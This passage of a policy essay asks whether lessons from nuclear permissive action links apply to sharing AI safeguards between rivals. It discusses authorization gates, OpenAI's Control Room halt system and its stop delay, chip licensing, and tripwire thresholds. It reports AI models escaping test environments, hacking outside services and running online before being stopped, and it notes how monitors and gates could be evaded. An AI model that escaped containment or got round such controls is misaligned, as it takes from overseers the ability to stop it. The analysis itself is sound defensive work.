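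A few years later, the Chinese general in charge of the weapons program was willing to resume the cooperation if an American official would state in writing that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get agreement in Washington to "legal" but never to "beneficial," and the laboratories did not resume their program. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organization, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject and that only talks among experts continue.

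The case fits Ding's account, though less neatly than the table suggests. The Americans had refused to share PALs long before the Cox report, as he would predict for a complex device when there is little trust between the two sides. But trust was growing when a political scandal unrelated to the locks destroyed it. The scientists' relationship was perhaps necessary, but people who had no part in it could end it.

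Hecker's memoir raises another problem with building such relationships to share safeguards. He thinks China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted any particular secret. A stolen design goes out of date, he observes, but knowing how to run a laboratory that produces designs can last forever. Chinese scientists who had trained in the United States brought home habits such as checking computer codes carefully against experiments. These habits are tacit knowledge too, and they are passed on during the same long visits that sharing a complex safeguard requires. Even if a government forbids its engineers to discuss warheads, it can hardly keep them from showing how good engineers think.

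Hecker nevertheless believes that cooperating was right, because China was going to build a first-rate weapons program anyway and the United States lost one of its few sources of information about it. His 1994 paper for the Energy Department also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the refusal protected American designs but did not keep PALs out of China.

### Pakistan: fences and helicopters

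After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American officials worried that extremists or disloyal officers might get hold of one. American help to secure the weapons increased after September 2001 and came to about $100 million. It paid for training and basic equipment, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and devices for detecting nuclear material, but not for permissive action links (PALs).

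American reluctance was only part of the reason. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock would contain a kill switch, a back door for disabling the weapon. This fear was reasonable for a modern PAL, because a Pakistani engineer who didn't fully understand the device could not have proved that only Pakistan could use it to disable the weapon. The United States could have removed the doubt by explaining every part, but it didn't want to.

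Complexity therefore made the lock hard to share, because the giver reveals more by explaining a complex device and the recipient has more trouble checking it. Fences and goggles raise neither problem, and they went to Pakistan without much difficulty, much as equipment for protecting nuclear materials went to China. Such equipment protects against thieves from outside, but it does much less to stop a rogue officer who is already inside the fence with a working weapon, which is what the lock is for.

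### Russia: helping a rival build its own

In December 1994, the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement that let their weapons laboratories work together on preventing accidents and theft. The Soviet Union had broken up three years before, Russian laboratories were short of money, and Americans worried about who was guarding the warheads. Scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other since 1992.

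One product was TOBOS, a system for monitoring the containers that hold stored warheads. American specialists contributed ideas and testing, but Russian engineers built the equipment, and Russian officials could see for themselves what it did. Sandia National Laboratories and a Russian weapons institute set up a facility in Moscow for testing storage equipment. The location gave the engineers easy access to Russian-made parts and let them demonstrate the results to the officials who would decide whether to use them. Another joint project, a container strong enough to withstand an explosion, began in 1994 with a paper by Russian scientists.

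This arrangement avoids the kill-switch problem, since a country has little reason to fear a back door in something its own people built. It also deals with the problem of tacit knowledge, because engineers who have built a system understand it and can repair it after the visitors leave. People who receive a finished system may not be able to do so.

The case supports only a limited conclusion, however, because TOBOS monitors the container from outside the warhead and so doesn't require either side to explain how a warhead works. It shows that rivals can jointly develop fairly sophisticated monitoring equipment, but not that they can share a lock like the late American PALs, which none of Ding's cases shows.

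Another explanation for why Russia got more than China is that Russia had less to learn. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had conducted about 45. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn." A slip in Moscow probably told the Russians something they already knew, while the same slip in Mianyang might have saved the Chinese years of work. On this view, the Americans could relax with Russia because they had less to lose, and this led to trust as much as trust led them to relax. Four cases are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, which have different implications for AI. If trust matters more, the two countries should bring their researchers together. If the gap in knowledge matters more, sharing is safest between laboratories with nearly equal knowledge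 and most dangerous for a leader whose advantage lies in know-how.

Trust doesn't ensure that anyone will work on safeguards, either. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated from the early 1990s until at least 2020. Hecker found that Russian sources describe a great deal of joint work on weapons science but hardly mention security or safety.

### Negative guidance

American officials had earlier tried passing complex knowledge to an ally without handing over a design. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration wanted to help France with its nuclear forces, but American law prevented direct assistance. The administration instead used "negative guidance," in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them only whether they were on the right track. DefenceTalk, a military news site, describes this as a way of skirting the law. Tertrais notes in *New Revelations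 in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that declassified American documents confirm the practice, which former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had mentioned in his memoirs in 1991. In 1973 the subjects included the trigger of the French warhead.

The method has advantages. The recipient has to do its own work, so it learns to build the device and has no foreign part to distrust. The giver reveals nothing about a subject until the recipient has worked it out independently, and learns a good deal about the recipient's program in the process.

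Still, a short answer can carry a lot of information. Twenty truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility among about a million, if the person asking chooses the questions well. The value of an answer depends on how hard it would be to find another way. If each mistake would otherwise lead to a failed nuclear test, being told "you are on the wrong track" may be more useful than a page of drawings.

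Limits on what scientists share are also hard to enforce. The historian William Burr, in a text that the blogger Pete (2020) reproduces, cites interviews by the political scientist Richard Ullman with people who knew the French program. Those people had "no confidence that anyone really knew" what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner. Once the scientists were allowed to talk, the White House had little control over how much they said.

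Helping a rival is also harder because the recipient has to disclose information first. France could describe its warhead to the Americans because it did not expect to fight them. To get the same kind of help, China would have had to show an opponent the weak points of its own weapons. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory that wanted an American opinion on its monitoring system would have to explain how it watches its models, including, presumably, what it misses. The American reply could also be valuable in its own right, because an experiment on a large model can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and researchers often tell each other in casual conversation which experiments are not worth running.

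### Sorting AI safety work by risk

Ding's cases are about nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues similarly ask which kinds of technical AI safety research rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. The paper's 22 authors include people from Oxford, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They cite Ding's work on the early PALs.

They distinguish four risks. Joint work might push forward the world's most advanced AI capabilities, which could be bad whoever gets them. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. Or it might give the rival a chance to do harm directly, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

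They consider each risk in four areas of work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
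|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols do best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold, without teaching each other to build anything. The main risk is political, since governments and companies have often used standards bodies to favor their own industries.

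Verification is relatively safe to share because the verifier checks a claim that has already been made and doesn't look for new facts. For example, asking whether a company trained a model on a certain dataset is narrower than asking what data it used. The parties can also agree in advance on what an inspector may learn, as countries in the Open Skies Treaty did when they let each other's aircraft fly over with cameras of limited resolution. In practice, though, an inspector in a data center might notice how its security works, and a rival that helped write the checking software might leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people to find flaws in it.

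Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety research can also train a dangerous model, and software that makes safety experiments easier may speed up other experiments. Shared use does make it easier to notice what the other side is doing. General testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, carries little of this risk.

Evaluations have a problem similar to RAND's worry about dual use. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use may also improve the model in ordinary use. One such technique, telling a model to think step by step, began as an instruction in a prompt, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models. Tests for weapons skills also risk exposing secret knowledge.

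These ratings are expert judgment, not the result of experiments or counts of leaks from past projects, and the paper sets no threshold at which a "minimal" risk becomes "moderate." Nothing in the table rates higher than moderate, so the differences between areas are modest even if one accepts every entry. The paper covers only risks and leaves benefits for later work, which matters a great deal because the safest subject to discuss may also be the least useful. It acknowledges most of these limits and says that governments shouldn't avoid infrastructure and evaluations because of these ratings.

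Their question also differs from the one about gifts because they consider joint research, in which the rival gets access to shared systems and can tamper with them. A country that publishes a safeguard's design gives the rival no such access, so for gifts the last column of the table matters much less, and the columns about catching up and exposing secrets matter most.

A safeguard that is low-risk to share can still be hard to transfer. Verification is rated well on risk, but some of it is among the hardest work in the field. Methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification cannot yet handle language models, and checking how chips are used may require tamper-resistant hardware that barely exists. By Ding's reasoning, transferring such work would require long contact between engineers. A government choosing what to share would have to consider both how much a safeguard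 reveals and how much the recipient must learn to make it work.

### The lock of 1962 or the lock of the 1990s?

The three kinds of AI safeguard do not match the four areas exactly. A tripwire, for example, belongs to two areas. It includes a rule, "if a model can do this, stop and review," which is a protocol and one of the easiest things to share. It also needs a test of whether the model can do it, which is an evaluation and one of the harder things to share. A country could share the rule quickly, but the rule might do little good without the test.

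The paper discusses monitoring under infrastructure, but with an exception. Bucknall and colleagues say that cooperating on tests of monitoring systems doesn't seem to carry the same risks as cooperating on tests of the models themselves. This is plausible, because learning that a monitor misses certain attacks doesn't make the monitored model more capable, though it may help someone get past the monitor.

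The framework does not treat authorization gates separately. The closest it comes is its discussion of standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft, which cites cryptography, where countries have agreed on international standards while keeping their own secure implementations. A gate designed this way would resemble the 1962 lock, because its principle would be public and the recipient would choose its own parts and keys. A gate built into the circuitry of an advanced chip would be closer to the 1990s lock, since explaining the gate might require explaining the chip.

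Whether a safeguard can be safely shared seems to depend more on how deep it sits than on which of the three kinds it belongs to. A filter that reads a model's answers before they reach the user sits outside the model, so engineers can describe it without describing the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself, so it is more like one-point safety than like a lock. A company that taught a rival to do it well would also teach the rival something about training models in general. Knight and Singer likewise would discuss tools outside the model but not its inner workings.

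The idea behind a filter, using one model to watch another, is simple, and Chinese laboratories have surely heard it. But making even a filter work requires examples of what to catch, a sense of how many false alarms users will tolerate, and people who notice when attackers change their methods. Most of that is tacit knowledge of the kind Ding has in mind, held by the teams that run these systems every day.

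Unlike a PAL, a trained filter is a file, and a company can send a copy to a rival in minutes. The copy contains much of what its makers learned, whether or not they could put it into words. Ding's theory supposes that such knowledge travels with people, but the file carries some of it without them. The recipient will still need more of that knowledge to adapt the filter to its own models and keep it up to date. The file also gives the recipient the whole device to take apart, whereas the Americans gave away only the idea in 1962.

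If the more useful AI safeguards need contact between experts, the United States and China are better placed for it than their weapons laboratories were. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. But the researchers who collaborate are mostly at universities, working on things they mean to publish. The people with the tacit knowledge run defenses at the leading companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them quiet even when their governments do not object.

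Timing may matter as much as contact. The PAL was easy to explain in 1962 partly because it was new and crude, but after thirty years of improvements the United States wouldn't discuss it with China. AI safeguards could become hard to share much sooner. Many of today's filters and approval steps sit outside the model, so one company can describe them to another. If developers move more of that protection into the model's training or into the chips, a rival will need help from the engineers as well as a description of the idea.

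## Do authorization gates still hold when the rival knows their design?

A company that tells a rival how it approves dangerous actions also reveals what an intruder would have to get past. Whether that weakens the gate depends on how much its security relies on keeping the design secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Wikipedia's *Security through obscurity* quotes a discussion of nuclear command that describes openness about nuclear controls as "a modern reincarnation" of his doctrine, because officials valued a lower risk of accidental war more than secrecy.

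### Why the secret should be in the key

Consider a lock with a six-digit code that shuts permanently after ten wrong entries. The code has a million possible values, so a thief who tries ten of them gets in once in 100,000 times. Reading the full specification doesn't improve those odds, as long as the owner chose the code at random and the counter works. (The eight zeros reported for the Minuteman force would fail the first condition.)

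*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. First, an owner can use different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does limited damage, but it is hard to keep changing the design. Second, the owner can calculate how long a random key will resist guessing, while nobody can calculate how long an enemy will take to work out a design.

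Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the design is sound, and publishing an unsound design does make it less secure. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives an example in which a commander sends orders as three-digit numbers. Even numbers mean "attack Russia," odd numbers mean "attack China," and an order is genuine only if dividing it by 337 leaves a remainder of 12. A spy who knows the scheme but not the correct remainder has about one chance in 337 of forging an order from scratch. But if the spy intercepts the genuine order 12 and knows that it means Russia, the spy can add 337 to get 349, which has the same remainder but is odd, and so redirect the attack to China. A spy who didn't know the scheme would be unlikely to think of adding 337. Secrecy therefore gives the commander some protection, though a better scheme would give more.

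The code example also assumes that the thief has to attack the real lock. A warhead's counter is a physical part in one place, but someone who steals an encrypted file can copy it and try ten codes on each copy. At a thousand codes a second, trying a million codes takes less than seventeen minutes. Software engineers therefore use much longer keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

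### When disclosure helps the defender

Peter Swire, an American law professor, thought that computer experts applied the principle too widely. On Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, he said that one way to frame his work was to ask how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalizes. His 2004 model, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

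| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

How much a hidden design helps depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but later ones learn to walk around it. The defender can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones, which is roughly like changing the code on a lock. Attackers can probe most software repeatedly with little effort, so a secret design soon stops protecting it. A military base may face only one serious attack, and in that case a hidden defense can decide the outcome.

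Princeton CITP thinks this makes the two communities look further apart than they are. A navy keeps a troopship's route secret because it cannot encrypt the ship. CERIAS, a computer security center at Purdue University, agrees that relying mainly on secrecy is brittle, but considers making an attacker's work harder a legitimate goal in itself. That is a fair defense of keeping the tamper protection in modern PALs secret, since the code should stop a thief and not knowing the mechanism slows the thief down.

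Swire's model needs one adjustment for gifts to a rival, because the rival is both an attacker that might target the giver's gate and a defender that the giver hopes will build its own. Swire puts military defenses among the things to keep secret partly because an army can send improvements down its own chain of command without telling anyone else. A rival is outside that chain, so the giver can improve the rival's defenses only by disclosing something to it. The PAL disclosures of 1961–63 gave a Soviet thief little help and could have helped Soviet lock designers a good deal, so they belong with open source in Swire's table.

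An AI gate belongs there too if its strength lies in a key. Four kinds of gate are in use or under discussion.

| Gate | What stays secret | Maturity | What a rival needs besides a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorization for weapons | The codes that prove an order is genuine | Decades old for nuclear weapons, mostly policy for autonomous ones | Secure communications and the will to follow the rule |
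| Approval by several people | Each person's key or login | Ordinary technology, uneven practice | Approvers who are able to refuse |
| Central halt system | The credentials for giving or canceling a stop order | In use at OpenAI in 2026 | One checkpoint that every job must pass |
| Licensed chips | The key that signs the licenses | Mostly a proposal | Tamper-resistant chips and a way to make them |

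### Human authorization for weapons

American nuclear weapons follow a rule of "authorization, environment, intent." The president or a lawful successor must authorize the use, the weapon must sense the right physical conditions, and the officer in command must unambiguously order it. Anyone can read this rule in Anderson's textbook, but knowing it does not help them fire a warhead, because the rule does not include the codes.

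The US–China statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons reveals even less, since it describes no device and contains no secret. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call it the most significant result of talks with otherwise modest outcomes, and describe it as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control entirely.

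The narrower reading of the rule would still let an AI system interpret the radar data, estimate the size of an attack and draw up the options, leaving a president a few minutes to say yes or no. The president would make the final decision, but nearly all the information behind it could come from the AI. Neither government can see from outside which reading the other follows. A government gives up nothing by publishing the rule, and a rival needs no technical help to adopt it, so the rule's value depends almost entirely on whether the rival intends to follow it.

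Fifty-five countries have endorsed an American-led declaration that prioritizes human oversight of autonomous weapons. A coded lock on the launcher, modeled on those for nuclear weapons, would be fairly easy to build. Requiring approval after launch is harder, because militaries want autonomy partly for places where an enemy jams the radio, and a weapon without a radio link cannot receive approval.

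Nuclear forces have already faced this problem. Britain worried that its submarines might be unable to fire if an attack had killed everyone entitled to send the codes. Each submarine therefore carries the arming material in safes under its officers' control, with a letter from the prime minister about when to use it. A human still gives the authorization, but without knowing the circumstances in which it would be used. An autonomous weapon that works for hours without contact would similarly depend on authorization given in advance, whatever the design of its lock.

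### Approval by several people

In October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an aircraft carrier. He needed the agreement of the two other senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. This authorization gate did not rely on any secret, so knowing the rule would not have helped the Americans defeat it.

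AI companies can use the same kind of rule before anyone copies a model's weights, the parameters that make up the trained model. Cryptography can enforce it. The company encrypts the stored weights and divides the key by "secret sharing," which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws a line through 7 on the vertical axis of a graph, say y = 7 + 3x, and gives one employee the point (1, 10) and another the point (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and read off 7. Either point alone fits a line through any number on the axis, so one employee knows nothing about the key. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.)

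The method can handle complicated rules. Anderson imagines a British rule under which any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. The ministers get points on a line, and the generals get points on a plane that contains the line. Three points are enough to fix a plane. An intruder who knows this design and has bribed one minister still has no part of the code.

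Authorization gates rely on ordinary security measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 11 companies' safety policies include security for model weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes storing credentials in a key management service and giving staff temporary access to only what they need. A capable Chinese laboratory could build all of this from published work. But divided keys protect weights only in storage. To run the model, a company has to decrypt the weights and load them onto its chips, where an intruder with enough access can copy them without anyone's approval.

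A committee usually approves a model's release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar bodies at other labs. Google DeepMind's internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A rival can easily copy these structures, but the protection is harder to copy because an adviser whom the leadership can overrule cannot block a decision as Arkhipov could.

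OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a gate on training itself. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would be a full argument from evidence, as in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. A rival could use the template but would have to gather its own evidence.

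More approvers do not always make a gate much stronger, because their errors may not be independent. If they were independent, five checkers who each miss one error in ten would all miss the same error only once in 100,000 times. The US Air Force reasoned this way about loading missiles, but in 2007 a crew mistakenly loaded six live nuclear missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The weapons were missing for 36 hours. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. The storage handlers had an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown live warheads, the control center did not check the numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the missiles.

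The errors were not independent, because everyone had relied on someone else. If a crew skips its checks together on only one day in a hundred, the true failure rate is about a thousand times the calculated one. A rival could not learn this from a description of the procedure, and its engineers might well assume independence too.

### Central halt systems

OpenAI had good reason to want a faster way to stop its models. In July 2026, some of them broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

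In November the company described a central system for tracking and stopping every research job that runs a model (OpenAI's *Control Room*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), goes through the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and raises an alarm or orders a pause, depending on the risk.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
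3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The whole process takes up to 35 seconds from the stop order because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. A PAL likewise stays locked by default.

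September's two and a half hours include the time people took to notice the problem and decide what to do, so they are not directly comparable with the 35 seconds. The 35 seconds still matter, because a thousand copies of an agent, each acting once every five seconds, would take 7,000 more actions before the last one stopped.

Anyone who reads Chinese can now learn how this gate works, much as Soviet diplomats could read about PALs in the *Saturday Evening Post*. A rival still could not cancel a stop order without the right credentials. It would learn that a stopped job may keep running for another half minute, and that disabling Control Room would halt OpenAI's frontier research. A saboteur might value the second fact, but would have to break into OpenAI's network to use it. The later PALs had a similar drawback because repeated wrong codes disabled the weapon. In both cases, the designers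 would rather have the system become unusable than lose control of it.

Copying the system would take more work than understanding it. Every job has to go through the checkpoint, so a company whose researchers start jobs on several clusters with their own scripts would first have to find all those jobs. OpenAI uses the system for all its frontier research and is still extending it to other research jobs, while its public products rely on separate arrangements. A rival would also need a way to decide when to stop a job, and if that is a monitoring model, sharing the model raises different problems.

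### Chips that need a license

A halt system works only where the company's own software is in control. Some proposals would therefore put the gate into the chip, which would run at full speed only with a valid license. These proposals rely on digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a related public key that cannot make them.

The licensing authority writes a short message with the chip's serial number and an expiry date, signs it with a private key and sends it to the chip's owner. The chip uses the matching public key to check the signature. It also checks the serial number, compares the date with its internal clock, and slows down or stops when the license expires. Some designs would count operations instead, because an owner can tamper with a clock. A rival who knows the whole design, including the public key, still cannot write a valid license without the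 private key.

Nuclear engineers similarly had to ensure that a technician who disarms one bomb to change its battery doesn't learn the code that unlocks them all. American systems now use public-key cryptography to prevent this. Bellovin's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* discusses reports that link the early history of public-key cryptography to nuclear weapons.

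The signature would remain secure if the design were disclosed, but the chip might not. Its owner has physical access to it and can disturb the power supply while the chip checks the signature, or look for a way to bypass the checking circuit. This is an extreme form of Swire's repeated attack. Someone who steals one PAL-protected warhead may ruin it on the first attempt, whereas the owner of 10,000 chips can destroy fifty while learning how to unlock the rest. Detailed drawings would make this easier, so the makers would probably publish the licensing scheme and keep the physical protection secret, as the United States has done with PALs. The chip would then only partly satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle.

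A license also stops a chip only when it expires, so a chip stolen on the second day of a thirty-day license works for another 28 days. A rival that wanted such chips would need to design the gate into its own, with tamper resistance that the industry has barely developed so far. It would presumably insist on holding the signing key, because a chip that depends on an opponent's key looks like a back door.

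### A bomb waits to be armed

All four gates draw on the PAL, but a PAL guards a weapon that does nothing until someone arms it, which nobody should authorize in peacetime. An AI system is useful only while it is working, and it may take thousands of actions an hour, far more than anyone can approve. Unlike a warhead, it can also be copied, and the copy may run on hardware that has no gate.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can also look for a way around its lock. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published description of a gate may reach the models behind it as well as the rival, which is another reason to put the secret in a key rather than in the gate's design.

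One partial solution is to guard the dangerous action instead of the AI system. A permissive action link locks a nuclear bomb until someone enters a code, but the pilot needs no code to fly the plane. Similarly, a company could let an agent work freely but require human approval before it moves money, copies model weights or releases a weapon. This works for dangers that someone has listed in advance, but it does little to stop an agent that does harm through many ordinary steps, such as a fraud made up of individually harmless emails.

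Control Room instead replaces the single decision to switch a model on with a steady series of short permissions. The model never stays on for more than about half a minute after the last check. Humans don't have to approve each action, but they can withdraw approval at any time, provided they or their monitors notice the problem.

Nuclear designers' usual rule also did not fit one weapon, the atomic demolition munition. Troops were to carry it to the target and set it off with a timer, so there was no distinctive flight for a sensor to recognize. The designers required a special container instead. AI developers face the same difficulty, since a model helping a criminal write code is in much the same situation as one helping an engineer. They also use containers, namely closed test environments, but the events of July and September show that these can leak.

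Sharing a gate with a rival can still be worthwhile even if the rival has hardware without one. The Soviet government could always have built bombs without locks, and PALs could not restrain a leader who wanted to fire. But leaders had their own reasons to want PALs, which restrained officers, allies and thieves. A Chinese laboratory that installed a halt system would likewise protect itself against its own runaway agents and careless staff. Americans would benefit even if the same laboratory could run a model elsewhere without the system.

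Copying is the more serious problem, and none of these answers helps once a model's weights have been copied. The thief can then run as many copies as the available hardware allows, without the owner's gates, whereas a thief who unlocks one warhead gets only one bomb and the others stay locked.

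## Do tripwires and danger tests still work once the rival has them?

An authorization gate stops anyone who lacks the key, so its owner can reveal everything about it except the key. A tripwire has no key and protects people only if a developer looks for a particular danger, recognizes it and then acts. Each step depends on a different part of the tripwire. The threshold is the ability or behavior that counts as too dangerous, the test shows whether a model has reached it, and the response is what the developer must do next.

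An if-then commitment is a policy that ties a threshold to a response. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes a common form. If a model could help technically unskilled people carry out cyberattacks they otherwise couldn't, the developer tightens its information security and makes sure the model refuses such requests. If a model could automate AI research itself, the developer might need security that can keep out a foreign state.

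Two adversaries, the rival and the model under test, could exploit a published tripwire. The rival state or company may learn from it what the giver knows about weapons or how advanced the giver's models are. The model could exploit the test because publishing it for a rival's benefit may put it in both sides' training data.

### One threshold and what it triggers

Anthropic (2026) publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, including one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, the earlier wording described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3, from May 2026, instead describes a model that could replace the world's leading specialists throughout the development of a new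 weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher threshold, because a model could help a good team a great deal without being able to replace the best people in the field.

A rival can read this threshold and adopt it the same day. The rival would learn what one American company considers intolerable, but not how to make a weapon.

The test is harder to hand over. Nobody can directly measure whether a model could replace a leading specialist, so testers have to use a proxy. In a human uplift study, for example, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. The task has to be harmless but resemble a step at which weapon makers usually fail, so someone has to know which steps those are and what a correct answer looks like.

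The response is also mostly public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections at the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on who can use it, and security controls. In October 2024 Anthropic published a fairly detailed plan for these protections, which included planting fake model weights on its systems to catch intruders. An intruder who has read the plan knows that decoys exist but still can't tell which files are fake, so publishing the plan does little to weaken it.

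| Part | For new chemical and biological weapons | Effect of giving it to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model could replace leading specialists throughout a weapon's development | The rival gets a rule it can adopt at once |
| Test | Tasks that stand in for the hard steps, with correct answers and a way to score them | The rival may learn which steps are hard, and gets a score to aim at |
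| Response | Filters, limits on access, security controls | The rival gets a checklist, but has to build the protections itself |

A laboratory that adopts another company's threshold also has to keep up with changes to it. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, the latest being version 3.4. A Chinese laboratory that had copied the February text would by now have a different rule from Anthropic's, and might not know it.

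### When a threshold reveals something

In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss in unofficial talks without leaking sensitive information. They counted red lines and company safety frameworks as low-risk because people can discuss both without mentioning unpublished technical details.

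An American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough that the government should examine them before release. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the order keeps the benchmark secret because the thresholds could reveal something about American offensive and defensive cyber operations.

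A published danger threshold could reveal a government's secret capabilities. Suppose the threshold for a dangerous model were finding a certain kind of software flaw in less than a day. A foreign intelligence service might conclude that American agencies need about a day themselves. Anthropic's biological threshold instead compares a model with the world's leading specialists, whose skill isn't secret. So a threshold is probably safe to publish if it measures a model against public knowledge or the harm the model could do, but not if it measures the model against a secret government capability.

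A company can also reveal something about its models' capabilities by announcing that it has crossed a threshold. Guest and Williams point out that even without an announcement, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that a developer's models have become more capable if it starts testing for a particular danger or suddenly adds precautions. Some advice about testing is useful only to developers whose models have reached a certain level, so a company that offers it implies that it has such a model.

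Anthropic provided an example in November 2026 with another of its thresholds, the point at which AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's prospectus, which any rival can read, in which Anthropic declares that it has reached this point. The company based this on the models it expects to build and the speed of its work, not on anything its current models had shown. A day earlier, in its published assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the judgment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

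People at Anthropic applied this tripwire by looking at the trend and making a judgment; no test triggered it. The company had already written in February that ruling out its research threshold was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. A rival that copied the threshold and all its tests would still have to make that judgment itself. The wording also confused readers of the February policy, who couldn't tell whether "doubling" applied to progress in AI or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic had to explain in April that it meant progress. Two governments working in two languages should expect more confusion of this kind.

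It is unclear whether letting a rival learn how far ahead the giver is would be harmful. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races. More disclosure makes the race more dangerous in the older model, but in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Guest and Williams think ordinary national-security concerns, such as showing a rival where to direct its effort, are the firmer reason for caution.

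### Software, questions and technique

The parts of a test differ as much as the parts of the tripwire do. Testers need software to run the test, questions or tasks to give the model, and a technique for getting the model's best performance.

The software is the easy part to share. Anyone can download Inspect, a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that gives tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the result. In June 2026 AISI released further parts of the software behind its own evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing Inspect or Moonshot, a similar toolkit from Singapore.

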